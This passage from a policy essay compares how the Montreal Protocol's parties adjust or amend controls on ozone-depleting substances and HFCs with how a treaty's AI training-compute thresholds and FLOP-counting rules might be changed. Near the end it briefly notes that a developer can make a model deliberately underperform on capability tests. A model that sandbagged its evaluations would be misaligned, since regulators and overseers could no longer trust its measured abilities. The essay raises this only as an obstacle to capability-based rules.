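By 2018 developed countries were two years from the end of general HCFC use. After that they could use 0.5 per cent of their baseline each year until 2030, but only to service existing refrigeration and air-conditioning equipment. TEAP had reported a continued need for HCFCs in fire protection and a few niche applications. The United States proposed an adjustment, Australia and Canada jointly proposed another, and Russia asked for medical aerosols and rocket-engine solvents to be included. Nigeria warned that this could open a "floodgate" of requests for exemptions (Ripley, Kantai and colleagues, 2018, *Summary of the Thirtieth Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*).

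The parties accepted the extra uses but kept the 0.5 per cent allowance. The Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments agreed by the Thirtieth Meeting of the Parties* adds servicing for fire equipment already in place, solvents for making rocket engines, and aerosols for treating burns. From 2030, developing countries will be able to use their 2.5 per cent allowance for the same purposes.

The Quito adjustment did not directly loosen any limit on quantity, but it did make lawful some uses that the treaty would have prohibited from 2020. When the US Environmental Protection Agency adopted new HCFC rules in 2020, it said that allowing HCFC-123 for older fire equipment would "grant or recognize an exemption or relieve a restriction". A government that had opposed those uses was worse off, even though the permitted percentage stayed the same.

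A second change in the Quito text could matter more. It lets the parties permit whatever HCFC production or consumption is necessary for uses they agree are essential, with no numerical cap. The parties normally grant such exemptions by ordinary decision, without a new adjustment. At the same meeting, for example, they used an existing clause to approve methyl bromide for strawberries and tomatoes in Argentina and for mills and houses in South Africa. If a compute treaty required notice and a special majority to raise a threshold but let an ordinary meeting exempt individual training runs, a government that wanted looser rules would ask for exemptions instead.

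Earlier adjustments contain small relaxations too. The 1987 text required a 20 per cent cut in CFCs from July 1993. The London adjustment replaced that step with a larger cut in 1995, leaving the limit at the 1986 level until then. The Copenhagen adjustment replaced this schedule before it could have much effect. In 1997 the parties gave developing countries a separate baseline for CFC production, replacing one based on their consumption. As written, this could give a higher production limit to a country that made more CFCs than it used. The same meeting widened the methyl bromide exemption from "critical agricultural uses" to "critical uses", but also brought the phase-out forward by five years.

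The wording of Article 2(9) leaves room for adjustments that raise limits as well as lower them. The *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, as it now stands, lets the parties decide on "adjustments and reductions", and the word "adjustments" would add little if every adjustment had to be a reduction. The original wording covered adjustments and reductions "from 1986 levels", but the London Amendment removed that phrase. A state opposing a large increase could still cite the preamble, which gives the elimination of ozone-depleting substances as the ultimate objective.

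An adjustment can probably loosen a limit, at least modestly. No adjustment has postponed a final phase-out date, so the record doesn't show whether the parties could lawfully undo one. At Quito, several developing countries sought a further loosening to allow more HCFCs for air conditioning in very hot countries after 2025. Other delegates feared a "blank check", and the parties set no new limit. The final decision, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXX/2*, commits the parties only to examining the schedule's flexibility.

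Tightening and loosening also affect dissenters differently. Article 2(11) lets any party apply stricter rules than the Protocol requires, so a state that votes against a looser limit can keep the old one at home. But it can't stop its neighbours from following the looser limit, and they share the same atmosphere. Similarly, a government could keep its own ban at 10^25 FLOP after the parties to a compute treaty raised the threshold to 10^26, but it would still be exposed to models trained abroad. A compute clause should therefore specify whether the parties may raise a threshold as well as lower it, because the Protocol's wording could lead to a dispute at a critical time.

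### How much the procedure explains

The adjustment procedure made agreed cuts binding sooner and on every party, but it is much harder to credit the procedure with the agreement itself. The rules changed little between 1990 and 2018, yet under them the parties brought the CFC phase-out forward by four years at Copenhagen and relaxed the HCFC controls at Quito. They went eight years without an adjustment after Beijing and eleven after Montreal, although they could have adopted one at any annual meeting if they had an assessment and a timely proposal.

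In March 1988, two years before the London meeting, the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of scientists that NASA had organised, reported that ozone was thinning over populated northern latitudes as well as over Antarctica. Later that month DuPont, the largest manufacturer of CFCs, announced that it would phase them out. Delegates therefore came to London with evidence of more serious ozone loss than they had known about in 1987, and DuPont no longer opposed an end date.

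The availability of substitutes probably explains most of the differences between chemicals. Refrigerators worked well enough with a different gas. Methyl bromide was harder to replace on some crops, so its phase-out came later and with exemptions. Some users of halons had no good replacement even in 2018, but they could draw on old stocks. Ripley and colleagues report that TEAP's halons committee estimated that 37,750 tonnes of halon-1301 were still available at the end of that year. These stocks help explain how the parties could end production in developed countries so early without grounding aircraft. At Quito the panel found uses that still needed HCFCs, and the parties relaxed the rule for them.

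Companies also had something to gain. Firms that sold CFCs could sell the replacements too, and a worldwide deadline limited how long cheaper competitors could undercut a firm that switched early. Zaelke and Osho argue in the New Indian Express that binding schedules gave industry the confidence to invest. In IGSD's anniversary statement, Stephen Andersen, who founded and co-chaired TEAP, recommends building on the Protocol's finance and industry cooperation in a new methane treaty. All three worked on the Protocol and want to extend its model, and they don't compare it with a similar treaty that lacked these features. Their accounts are still useful evidence of what insiders think mattered, and none of them singles out the voting rule.

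The Multilateral Fund is the most direct explanation for why developing countries accepted earlier phase-outs. Decision XIX/6 explicitly ties the 2007 schedule to funding. A two-thirds vote alone couldn't have produced that bargain, because a majority of developing countries also had to agree, and outvoted governments would still have needed the means to convert their factories.

The evidence is weakest for the voting rule, since the parties apparently adopted every acceleration in the table by consensus. The possibility of a vote may have made holdouts more willing to compromise, but the public record of these rounds can't show how often that happened. The record does support the rule that an agreed change binds without ratification.

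### Which of these conditions exist for compute

Governments setting compute thresholds have some scientific evidence to draw on. Researchers can test whether a model helps with a cyberattack, for example, and a sufficiently alarming result could prompt governments to act, much as the ozone measurements did. But the ozone measurements showed damage already under way to something every country shared, whereas a decision to lower a compute threshold would usually rest on a forecast about models that nobody has trained yet.

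The biggest difference between ozone-depleting chemicals and training compute is in their substitutes. A new refrigerant provides the same cooling with less harm to ozone. The obvious substitute for training compute is a better algorithm, which provides the same capability, and the same danger, with fewer operations. Better algorithms therefore make a compute limit both easier to obey and less useful. Smaller specialised models are a closer match to a safe refrigerant, because a hospital that wants to read scans doesn't need a system that can also attack computer networks. But they can't replace a general-purpose model for customers who want one system for many tasks.

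Industry support would depend on whether the threshold triggers reporting or a ban. Large developers might well accept a lower reporting threshold, since they already keep the figures and their smaller rivals would have to report too. A lower ban threshold would take away the product they hope to sell without giving them a patented replacement. A company that wanted to slow down but feared losing its lead might still welcome an equal limit on every competitor. It would need much more confidence in verification than DuPont did, because a hidden training run could produce a decisive advantage rather than just the cheap refrigerant a hidden CFC plant could make.

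There is no Multilateral Fund for compute, though a small one would be easy to design for a reporting threshold. It could pay for inspectors, secure record-keeping and training in countries without a technical regulator. Under a ban, the incremental cost would be the value of the model a country could not build, including any military value, and no executive committee could price that the way it would price a factory conversion. Poorer countries might instead ask for access to the most capable permitted models, or for chips they could use below the threshold. Richer parties would have to agree to supply these before the first vote to lower the threshold, just as they agreed in 2007 to pay for the second conversions.

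## Why new substances needed amendments, from London to Kigali

The seven rounds of adjustments changed the limits on chemicals that the Montreal Protocol already covered, but none added a chemical. Under Article 2(10), in the text UNEP publishes, the parties can add a substance to an annex, or remove one, only through the slower amendment procedure in Article 9 of the Vienna Convention, which requires ratification. They must set the substance's first control measures in the same way. After that, they can tighten its limits by adjustment, which needs only a vote.

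### The two routes compared

| | Adjustment, Article 2(9) | Amendment, Article 2(10) |
|---|---|---|
| What it can do | Change the limits and weights of substances already in an annex | Add or remove a substance and set its first limits |
| Notice before the meeting | Six months | Six months |
| Vote if consensus fails | Two-thirds of those voting, including a majority of developing and a majority of developed countries | Two-thirds of those voting |
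| Ratification | None | Two-thirds of the parties, unless the amendment sets another number |
| Who is bound | Every party | Only parties that ratify |
| Normal start | Six months after the depositary's notice | Ninety days after enough parties have ratified |

A vote on an amendment is easier to win than a vote on an adjustment, because Article 9 doesn't require separate majorities among developing and developed countries. A government that loses a vote on an amendment can decline to ratify, so it needs less protection in the voting rule.

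By default, an amendment needs ratification by 132 of the Protocol's current 198 parties to enter into force. In practice, the parties write a lower number into the amendment itself. The London, Copenhagen and Kigali Amendments each needed twenty ratifications.

In London in 1990, the parties both adjusted and amended the Protocol. Their adjustments to the CFC and halon limits bound every party after 251 days. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin, the London Amendment added ten more CFCs, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform. It entered into force only on 10 August 1992, and only for the states that had ratified it.

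Suppose a country had joined the Protocol in 1989 and ratified nothing afterwards. By 1995 it would have had to meet the much stricter CFC-11 limits that the parties had adopted in London and Copenhagen, but it would have had no limit on carbon tetrachloride, a raw material for CFC-11.

The wait until August 1992 did little harm, because the new chemicals' first limits applied only from 1993. Uneven ratification was a bigger problem and lasted much longer. By July 2026, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 197 parties had ratified every amendment before Kigali, but the Beijing Amendment had taken more than a decade to reach that number.

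### HFCs and the objection about the treaty's mandate

Manufacturers turned to HFCs because the Protocol was phasing out CFCs and HCFCs, and more people were also buying refrigerators and air conditioners. HFC consumption was growing by 10–15 per cent a year in 2016, according to the Ozone Secretariat's briefing note *Kigali Amendment* (2026). Micronesia and Mauritius had proposed controlling HFCs in 2009, but the parties didn't adopt the amendment until 15 October 2016. If consumption grew at the 2016 rate throughout those seven years, it rose to between about 2 and 2.7 times its 2009 level.

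For much of that time several governments, including those of India, China and Brazil, argued that HFCs were outside the Protocol's scope. HFCs harm the climate, not the ozone layer, and the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change and its Kyoto Protocol already covered them. The choice of treaty also mattered in practice, because developing countries had no binding emission targets under the Kyoto Protocol, whereas under the Montreal Protocol they would eventually have to make cuts.

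Supporters of the amendment based their legal answer on the Vienna Convention, whose parties undertake to protect health and the environment against the adverse effects of changes to the ozone layer. The Convention's definition of those effects includes harmful changes in climate. The secretariat's note contains a version of this argument. The argument is somewhat strained, since an HFC warms the planet directly, without first damaging the ozone layer. It is stronger when applied to the phase-out as a whole, because the parties' own measures to protect ozone had created much of the demand for HFCs, so they had some responsibility for the consequences.

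The secretariat also makes a practical case for the Protocol, arguing that its limits on production and consumption suited HFCs better than the climate treaties' controls on emissions, because substitutes already existed for many uses. The secretariat is not a neutral judge of its own treaty, but by 2016 India had submitted its own proposal to phase down HFCs, which is some evidence that the argument persuaded people.

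The European Union had wanted the text to settle the question of mandate. The Ozone Secretariat's *Updated consolidation of the amendment proposals submitted by parties* (2016) shows that the EU proposed adding changes in climate to the preamble and creating an annex for HFCs, with an express statement that they were not "controlled substances". The EU dropped the separate category in July 2016 because the category no longer seemed necessary and would complicate the text. The final amendment, reproduced in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex I*, leaves the preamble unchanged and makes HFCs controlled substances. Article III says the amendment isn't meant to exempt HFCs from the climate treaties, so governments still have to deal with them under both regimes.

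The ratification rule probably made adding HFCs easier to accept, because a government that still thought the parties had exceeded their mandate could stay out of the amendment without leaving the Protocol. If the parties had added HFCs by a binding vote, the same government would have had strong reason to dispute the vote's legality. A compute treaty could avoid some disputes over its mandate by stating its purpose broadly, for example as protection against severe harm from advanced AI, while keeping its list of controlled activities narrow.

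### The Kigali bargain and its four schedules

A total of 41 parties had submitted four proposals to amend the Protocol by 2016: one from Canada, Mexico and the United States, one from India, one from the EU and its 28 member states, and one from eight island states. In April delegates asked the secretariat to combine them into one document showing, article by article, how each would change the Protocol. In July a contact group in Vienna drew up a table of the baselines, freeze dates and first cuts that different countries wanted. Delegates finished negotiating in Kigali at 7.45 on a Saturday morning, after an all-night session.

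India had asked for a definition of "full conversion costs" that covered patents, research and the profits a company loses when its factory closes. The amendment contains no such definition, but India got a place in the group with the latest deadlines.

Earlier controls mostly had one schedule for developed countries and another for developing ones. The Kigali Amendment divides each group in two. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), a July draft of the anniversary note, explains that some alternatives to HFCs work less well in very hot places. Ten countries in the Middle East and South Asia therefore got more time. Five developed countries in eastern Europe and central Asia got slightly easier terms at the start.

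The limits in the table are percentages of a country's baseline. The baseline is the country's average HFC consumption in certain years plus a share of its older HCFC baseline, both in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent.

| Group | HFC years in baseline | Share of HCFC baseline added | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most developed countries | 2011–2013 | 15% | 90% from 2019, 60% from 2024, 30% from 2029, 20% from 2034, 15% from 2036 |
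| Five developed countries | 2011–2013 | 25% | 95% from 2020, 65% from 2025, 30% from 2029, 20% from 2034, 15% from 2036 |
| Most developing countries | 2020–2022 | 65% | 100% from 2024, 90% from 2029, 70% from 2035, 50% from 2040, 20% from 2045 |
| Ten hot developing countries | 2024–2026 | 65% | 100% from 2028, 90% from 2032, 80% from 2037, 70% from 2042, 15% from 2047 |

The HCFC share allows for companies switching from HCFCs to HFCs. Suppose a country in the third group consumed an average of 10 million tonnes of HFCs in 2020–2022 and has an HCFC baseline of 4 million tonnes. Its combined baseline is 10 + 0.65 × 4, or 12.6 million tonnes. The "freeze" in 2024 therefore lets it consume 26 per cent more HFCs than its 2020–2022 average. Its limit stays above that average until 2035, when it drops to 8.8 million tonnes, and reaches its final level of about 2.5 million tonnes in 2045.

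The early results are better than those generous limits would suggest. The secretariat reports that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. In developing countries the peak came in 2022. The secretariat's draft calls that early fall a significant achievement, and it may be, but 2022 was the last year that counted towards most developing countries' baselines. Importers may have bought extra while it still raised their future allowance.

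The parties never set criteria for the easier developed-country schedule, which caused a problem when Azerbaijan, having ratified late, asked in July 2026 to join the countries on it. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the forty-eighth meeting of the Open-ended Working Group* (2026), one delegate pointed out that the countries already in that group had simply put themselves forward. Another doubted that the request would make much difference, since the two schedules are identical from 2029. The Working Group couldn't settle the matter and deferred it to the November meeting. A compute treaty with different schedules for different countries should state who qualifies for each, or every late joiner will have grounds to ask for the easiest one.

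### Twenty ratifications, then the other 178 parties

The Kigali Amendment entered into force on 1 January 2019, 808 days after its adoption. The text set that date as the earliest possible, so the wait was not due to slow ratification. The twentieth ratification had arrived more than a year earlier. The first limits for most developed countries began on the same date, but governments that wanted to start sooner could declare that they would apply the limits provisionally.

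Getting the remaining parties to ratify has taken longer. In November 2026 allAfrica reported that 176 of the 198 parties had ratified. The other 22 included Iran, Iraq and Qatar, from the ten hot countries, and Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan, from the five developed countries with easier terms. A third of the fifteen countries with special schedules had therefore not ratified, compared with about 9 per cent of the other parties. The numbers are small, and war, sanctions or slow parliaments could explain individual cases. But they do suggest that a later deadline on its own doesn't persuade a reluctant government to ratify, perhaps because a country whose first limit starts in 2028 may see little reason to hurry.

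A state that ratifies the amendment also accepts that the parties may later vote to tighten its limits without further approval from its parliament, because the developing-country schedules apply "subject to any adjustments" under Article 2(9). Staying out presumably avoids these adjustments, since they would change limits the state never accepted. This may make some governments hesitate to ratify, though none of the 22 has clearly said so.

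The other parties have two ways to put pressure on those that have not ratified the Kigali Amendment, and one is money. In July 2026, the experts who estimated the Multilateral Fund's needs for 2027–2029 told delegates that ratification would make the remaining developing countries eligible for HFC funding. Their estimate assumed that every party would ratify by the end of 2029, which they conceded might be too optimistic.

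Trade also gives countries a reason to ratify. From 1 January 2033, the Kigali Amendment bans parties from trading HFCs with states outside it. The ban also required at least seventy ratifications, a number passed long ago. Once it starts, a country without its own HFC factory would have to ratify or do without legal supplies from the parties. The delay gives governments time to join before the ban can hurt them. The ban has therefore had no direct part in the first 176 ratifications, although some governments may have acted with 2033 in mind.

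A compute treaty could also ban exports of AI chips to states that had not accepted a new control. The ban would have to start sooner than fourteen years after the control took effect. Refrigerant leaks and has to be replaced, so a country that loses its supplier runs short fairly soon, but a country that had spent those fourteen years stockpiling chips could keep training models on them after the ban began.

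### Nitrous oxide: what happened in 2026

The next candidate for an amendment may be nitrous oxide, which comes largely from agriculture. Unlike HFCs, it damages ozone, so it wouldn't raise the same objection. Lesotho told the Working Group in July 2026 that nitrous oxide emissions now matched those of all controlled ozone-depleting substances combined. Refindustry's *ABRAVA tracks Montreal Protocol talks affecting Brazil's HVACR sector* (2026) reported that a proposal to bring the gas under the Protocol had stalled because the parties "failed to reach consensus".

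According to the official report, however, Lesotho asked only for a study, not for controls. It withdrew even that request before the parties could decide on it, intending to submit a proposal at a later meeting.

Earth Negotiations Bulletin described a "heated debate" after the withdrawal. Besides the complaints about workload, one delegate objected that limits on nitrous oxide could affect fertiliser production and raise food prices, and said he could never agree to commitments outside the Protocol's scope. Switzerland answered that the gas also has industrial uses, which the Protocol could cover. Switzerland, the EU, Britain and South Africa welcomed further discussion.

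Russia made a weaker argument. It pointed to an existing protocol on air pollution in Europe and North America and denied any connection between nitrous oxide and atmospheric ozone. That protocol covers nitrogen oxides (the exhaust gases NO and NO2), which are different from nitrous oxide (N2O). Lesotho's request had cited the scientific panel's 2022 assessment, which described a very large increase in nitrous oxide as a threat to stratospheric ozone.

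The Working Group closed the item on the understanding that any party could raise it again. The opponents may not have gained much time, because a delegate speaking for a group of parties noted that the scientific panel's next four-yearly assessment would probably cover nitrous oxide whether or not anyone asked for a special study.

Lesotho does not seem to have brought the request back in November. The Ozone Secretariat reported that the Kigali meeting adopted 22 decisions. Its account of the main outcomes covers funding, HFC-23, destruction technology and the organisation of the expert panels, but does not mention nitrous oxide. KBC's *Civil society calls for increased funding to implement Kigali Amendment* reports that a Kenyan environmental group, speaking from outside the negotiations for itself and 13 other organisations, named rising nitrous oxide emissions as a threat to the ozone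 layer.

### Should a vote be able to add a substance?

The nitrous oxide debate shows why governments would want to keep the power to refuse new substances. A state that joined the Protocol in 1990 accepted limits on chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and fire extinguishers, and knew roughly which industries would have to change. If two-thirds of the parties could add any substance by a binding vote, that state might have to regulate fertiliser against its will. Some states would probably have refused to join on those terms, and the Protocol would have lost part of the near-universal membership that makes its adjustments so effective.

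A new substance can also bring new kinds of duty. The Kigali Amendment requires licences for HFC imports and exports. Since 2020 it has also required countries that make HCFCs or HFCs to destroy, as far as practicable, the HFC-23 their factories generate, and to report emissions from each plant. Changes like these often need new domestic legislation, so parliaments have a better claim to be consulted than when a deadline is brought forward by five years.

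Requiring an amendment for each new group of substances delays controls while a substitute spreads. HFCs were the second generation of replacements to need their own amendment, after HCFCs, which the parties added at Copenhagen in 1992. A third may follow, because Annex F names 18 HFCs but not the hydrofluoroolefins (HFOs) that manufacturers are already moving to. The groups that raised nitrous oxide in November also warned that fluorinated refrigerants cause pollution by PFAS, a large family of long-lasting synthetic chemicals. The Protocol's technology panel thinks people exaggerate this danger by treating all PFAS like the most toxic ones. If the groups turned out to be right about a particular refrigerant, though, the parties would have to propose, adopt and ratify another amendment to control it.

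The amendment procedure explains only part of the HFC delay. Seven of the years between 2009 and 2019 were spent reaching agreement, though Article 9 allowed supporters to put an amendment to a vote during that time. They could have adopted a text over India's and China's objections, but neither country would have had to ratify it, and both were important producers and markets. A binding vote would have given the supporters more leverage, but it is doubtful that they would have used it, given how strongly the parties prefer consensus. They would also have needed a majority of the developing countries.

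A narrower voting power might have covered HFCs without also covering nitrous oxide. The parties could have allowed a vote to add a chemical only if the expert panels found that industry was using it mainly to replace one the treaty already controlled. HFCs would probably have met that test, while nitrous oxide from farming would not. To protect consent, the treaty could have let a government object in writing within six months, as the Vienna Convention does for technical annexes. The weakness is that the largest producer of the substitute could have been the first to object. But the other parties would have been bound within months, and the objector would have had to explain itself in public instead of just leaving an amendment unratified.

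A compute treaty would face the same problem when developers found a way around whatever it counted. Suppose it limited training, and companies responded by training smaller models and using much more compute on each answer. A new limit on that use would affect data centres that have never trained a large model and that banks and hospitals depend on every day. A government that had ratified a limit on training could fairly say it had not agreed to this. But the HFC timetable would be far too slow for AI. Nearly ten years passed between the first proposal and the first binding limit, about three times as long as the current wave of compute treaty proposals has existed.

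Kigali's fixed start date and provisional application would be worth copying. Its threshold of twenty ratifications would not work, because twenty states without large data centres could bring a compute amendment into force without affecting any training runs. The Paris Agreement on climate change required ratification by at least 55 parties that together produced at least 55 per cent of global emissions. A compute amendment could similarly require ratification by states that together host at least two-thirds of the world's AI chips. Any country with more than a third of the chips could then block the amendment, but without that country's ratification, much of the world's computing would be outside the new limit anyway.

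## Which parts of a compute rule a vote could change

The parties to the Montreal Protocol can vote to tighten the limits on a listed chemical, but they need ratifications to list a new one. A compute treaty would have no such list, so its drafters would have to specify which changes need only a vote. A hypothetical rule might read, "Developers must report any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, counting all operations equally." Governments might later want to change the number, the counting rule, the quantity measured, or the consequence of crossing the threshold.

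| Part of the rule | Example of a change | Closest change in the ozone treaty | How the ozone parties make it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 10^25 becomes 10^24 FLOP | An earlier or deeper cut in CFCs | Adjustment |
| Counting rule | 8-bit operations count half | A new ODP or GWP for a listed gas | Adjustment |
| Thing measured | The rule also limits compute used to answer questions | Control of HFCs | Amendment |
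| Consequence | A ban replaces the duty to report | Trade bans and import licences for HFCs | Amendment |

In practice the parts overlap, because governments can sometimes get the effect of changing one part by changing another.

### The number

The numerical threshold seems to be the part of a compute rule most similar to an ozone phase-out schedule. When the parties moved the CFC phase-out from 2000 to 1996, they already knew which chemicals and factories the change would affect. Lowering a compute threshold from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP would not change which operations developers count or how they count them. Anyone who ratifies a compute threshold also knows that it will become outdated.

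An ozone limit is a percentage of a country's own past use, so tightening it mostly demands more of industries that the treaty already regulates. Lowering a compute threshold, by contrast, can bring in developers and models that no party had in mind when it consented, because the threshold determines who is regulated at all. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, cites an estimate that 10^25 FLOP corresponds to a training cost of about $7 million. That is well below the Commission's figure of "tens of millions of euros", and such estimates depend heavily on what they include. On the lower estimate, 10^24 FLOP would cost about $700,000, which a well-funded university laboratory could afford. If a vote lowered the threshold that far, a government that had ratified a rule for a few giant companies might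 have to supervise its universities or, under a ban, stop their work.

The parties to the Montreal Protocol have used an adjustment to bring countries under limits for the first time. The 1995 adjustment, recorded in the International Environmental Agreements Database, set developing countries' first dates for limiting HCFCs and methyl bromide. Those countries had warning, however, because both substances were already controlled and Article 5 already required the parties to set the dates by adjustment. A compute treaty could give similar warning by stating the lowest threshold that a vote may set.

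The objection also applies to a fixed threshold, because more models cross it as training runs grow. Erben and colleagues projected how many models would exceed 10^25 FLOP at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, and their estimates ranged from 25 to 2,007. A rule that covered a few models at signature could therefore cover hundreds without any vote, so a government that agrees to a number has not agreed to a fixed set of developers. Still, a government can try to forecast the effect of a fixed number, whereas it has little idea how the other parties will vote in ten years. That uncertainty is a reason to limit how much a vote can change, but not to require ratification for every change.

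### The counting rule

The parties to the Montreal Protocol can also adjust the ozone-depleting potentials (ODPs) used to weight each substance, as they did when they lowered methyl bromide's in 1995. UNEP's *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, agreed at Kigali, extended this power to global warming potentials. The parties have made only one round of adjustments since then, at Quito, and did not change any global warming potentials.

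A new GWP could matter much more than methyl bromide's new ODP, because countries switch between HFCs. Suppose a country's baseline, ignoring the HCFC share, is 1,000 tonnes of HFC-134a, which has a GWP of 1,430. The country has since replaced all of it with 1,000 tonnes of HFC-32, which has a GWP of 675, so its consumption is now 47 per cent of the baseline, under a limit of 50 per cent. If the parties raised HFC-32's GWP by a tenth, the same tonnage would count as 52 per cent of the baseline and the country would be in breach.

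The Kigali text has rules for uncertain and missing weights. Where a table gives a range of ODPs for an HCFC, the parties use the highest value. If an HCFC has no listed GWP, its GWP counts as zero until the parties adopt a value by adjustment. The zero makes a country's allowance smaller, because an HCFC's GWP matters mainly for calculating the country's HFC baseline.

A compute treaty would have a loophole if it counted unlisted types of operation as zero by default. If chipmakers introduced a new number format, developers could use it to train models of any size until the parties next met. An unlisted type of operation should therefore count in full until the parties decide otherwise.

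Number formats matter because developers can train models with less precise numbers. A chip does roughly twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10^24 operations in 16-bit format and 12 × 10^24 in 8-bit format. If w is the weight of an 8-bit operation, the total for the treaty is:

3 × 10^24 + w × 12 × 10^24

With equal weights (w = 1), the total is 1.5 × 10^25 and the developer has to report the model. If the parties set w at 0.5, the total falls to 9 × 10^24, which is below the unchanged threshold of 10^25, so the developer no longer has to report it. Any weight below about 0.58 has the same effect.

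Erben and colleagues recommend giving operations equal weight regardless of precision, because lower precision makes only a marginal difference to the capability of models trained with the same number of operations. Counting each 8-bit operation as half a 16-bit operation would come closer to measuring chip time, since it takes about half as long. A government worried about electricity use could defend half weight in good faith, but a government could also defend it just to help its leading developer escape the rule.

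The choice of counting rule can matter more than a tenfold cut in the threshold. A common estimate of training compute is 6ND, where N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and D is the number of tokens (fragments of text) in its training data. For 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. BitNet models replace most multiplications with much simpler one-bit operations, and Erben and colleagues suggest that the multiplier for a large one could be as low as 0.16 instead of 6. A BitNet model with the same size and training data would then count as 9.6 × 10^23 FLOP, below even a threshold of 10^24.

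The 0.16 figure is a weak basis for a legal weight because Erben and colleagues derived it from energy use, not a count of operations. A BitNet model may also be less capable than an ordinary model of the same size. But a developer could go further and argue that one-bit operations aren't floating-point operations at all, so the drafters of a treaty that counts only FLOP need an answer to that argument.

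Similar choices arise when developers combine models. If a developer joins ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, the treaty could count the sum, 10^26, or only the largest component, 10^25. Under a ban above 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the combined model would be illegal by the first count and legal by the second. Erben and colleagues prefer counting the largest component for practical reasons, although they acknowledge that developers could use this to hide compute.

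Some measurement questions are too minor for a vote. Erben and colleagues want developers to estimate compute both from their hardware records and from the size of the model and its data, then average the two results. The main text of their study uses the geometric mean, but the annex uses the harmonic mean. With estimates of 8.5 × 10^24 and 1.19 × 10^25, the geometric mean is just above 10^25 and the harmonic mean is just below it. Technical staff could settle such details, as long as they do so before anyone knows which developer will benefit.

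Larger changes to the weights are suitable for a vote, as they are under the Protocol, but they need limits because a developer's effective threshold is the stated threshold divided by the weight. If the parties lowered the threshold to 10^24 and doubled the weight of one type of operation, a model that used only that type would reach the threshold at 5 × 10^23 operations. A floor of 10^24 would therefore offer little protection if it applied only to the stated threshold.

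The parties could also start counting a new activity by raising its weight from zero. For example, developers often train models on synthetic data, which is text produced by other models. Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to make reusable synthetic data, though they note that a recital of the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that enhance a model. Raising the weight of this activity from zero to one would make developers count compute that a supplier may have used years earlier. To prevent such surprises, governments could fix the list of counted activities when they sign the treaty and allow later votes only on their weights.

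### The thing measured

A new measure is like a new substance because it can affect different people and require different records. Post-training, the training a developer does after the main run, could count as a new measure or as a change to an existing one. Erben and colleagues estimate that one form of it used about 1 per cent as much compute as the main run for Meta's Llama 3 405B model. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used about 20 per cent of the compute budget for its R1 model on post-training. If a treaty initially left post-training out, the parties could reasonably vote to add it to each developer's total, because the same developers would report slightly larger figures.

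A separate limit on post-training would affect many more people. *Article IV* of the model treaty published alongside the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has the same FLOP limits as the proposal by Scher and colleagues, including the ban on post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP. That ban could apply to a company that downloads a model and improves it but has never trained one from scratch. If a treaty didn't originally include a post-training limit, adding one should require an amendment.

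Adding the compute that models use to answer questions to the rule should also require an amendment. Erben and colleagues would leave this compute out of thresholds for developers, except when it forms part of training. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move and only about 10^11 to learn from it. A rule that counted only the learning step would have missed more than 99 per cent of the compute. The original definition of training therefore needs to include the compute a model uses to generate its own training data, so that closing this gap doesn't require an amendment.

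A limit on hardware would apply to the owners of chips, including cloud companies and perhaps weather services, whether or not they trained a model. President Biden's executive order required companies to report on models and, separately, on computing clusters with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 FLOP per second. A treaty could include both types of limit from the start, but agreeing to one would not commit a state to the other.

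A capability limit would come closest to addressing what worries governments. But test scores can change with the wording of a question, and a developer can deliberately make a model underperform. Nobody can test a model until it exists, so a ban based on capability would often take effect after the developer had paid for the training. Moving from compute to capability would change what developers must prove and when, which is a bigger change than most governments would want to decide by vote.

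### The consequence

The parties to the Montreal Protocol needed an amendment, not an adjustment, to require import licences for HFCs and plant-by-plant reports on HFC-23. By analogy, changing a compute rule's reporting duty into a ban should also require an amendment.

A vote that changes only a number can sometimes change a rule's consequence too. The London adjustment turned a cut in CFCs into a phase-out. If the parties to a treaty based on *A Narrow Path* voted to lower its ban from 10^27 to 10^25 FLOP, where licensing starts, they would abolish licensing without amending the licensing clause. Each consequence, such as licensing or a ban, therefore needs its own range of permitted thresholds, and the ranges should not overlap.

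*If Anyone Builds It* describes a duty to "report" training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, but this duty is much closer to a licence than to the EU's duty to notify. The government concerned has to hand over the training code before the run begins, and the treaty's agency can refuse permission if it doesn't get enough access to the data. If the agency doesn't respond within 30 days, the run is approved unless the agency extends the deadline. A government voting on the 10^22 figure would therefore be deciding who needs permission to train.

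The consequences of crossing a threshold can also become more severe while the threshold stays the same. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now restrict market access and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million. The EU's legislators had set this date in advance, but the provider of a model above 10^25 FLOP still had far more at stake in August than in July. If the parties to a treaty amend it to make the consequences of crossing a threshold more severe, they should use the same amendment to reconsider how far a vote may move that threshold.

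### Article 51(3) and the Joint Research Centre's framework

The EU gives its executive more freedom than Article 2(9) gives the ozone parties. Under Article 51(3) of the AI Act (AI Act Service Desk), the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission can also supplement the benchmarks and indicators that identify high-impact models. Under the ozone treaty, changing what is measured would require an amendment. Article 51(3) sets no floor or ceiling for the threshold. Its reasons for a change include better algorithms, which may favour a lower threshold, and more efficient hardware, which may favour a higher one.

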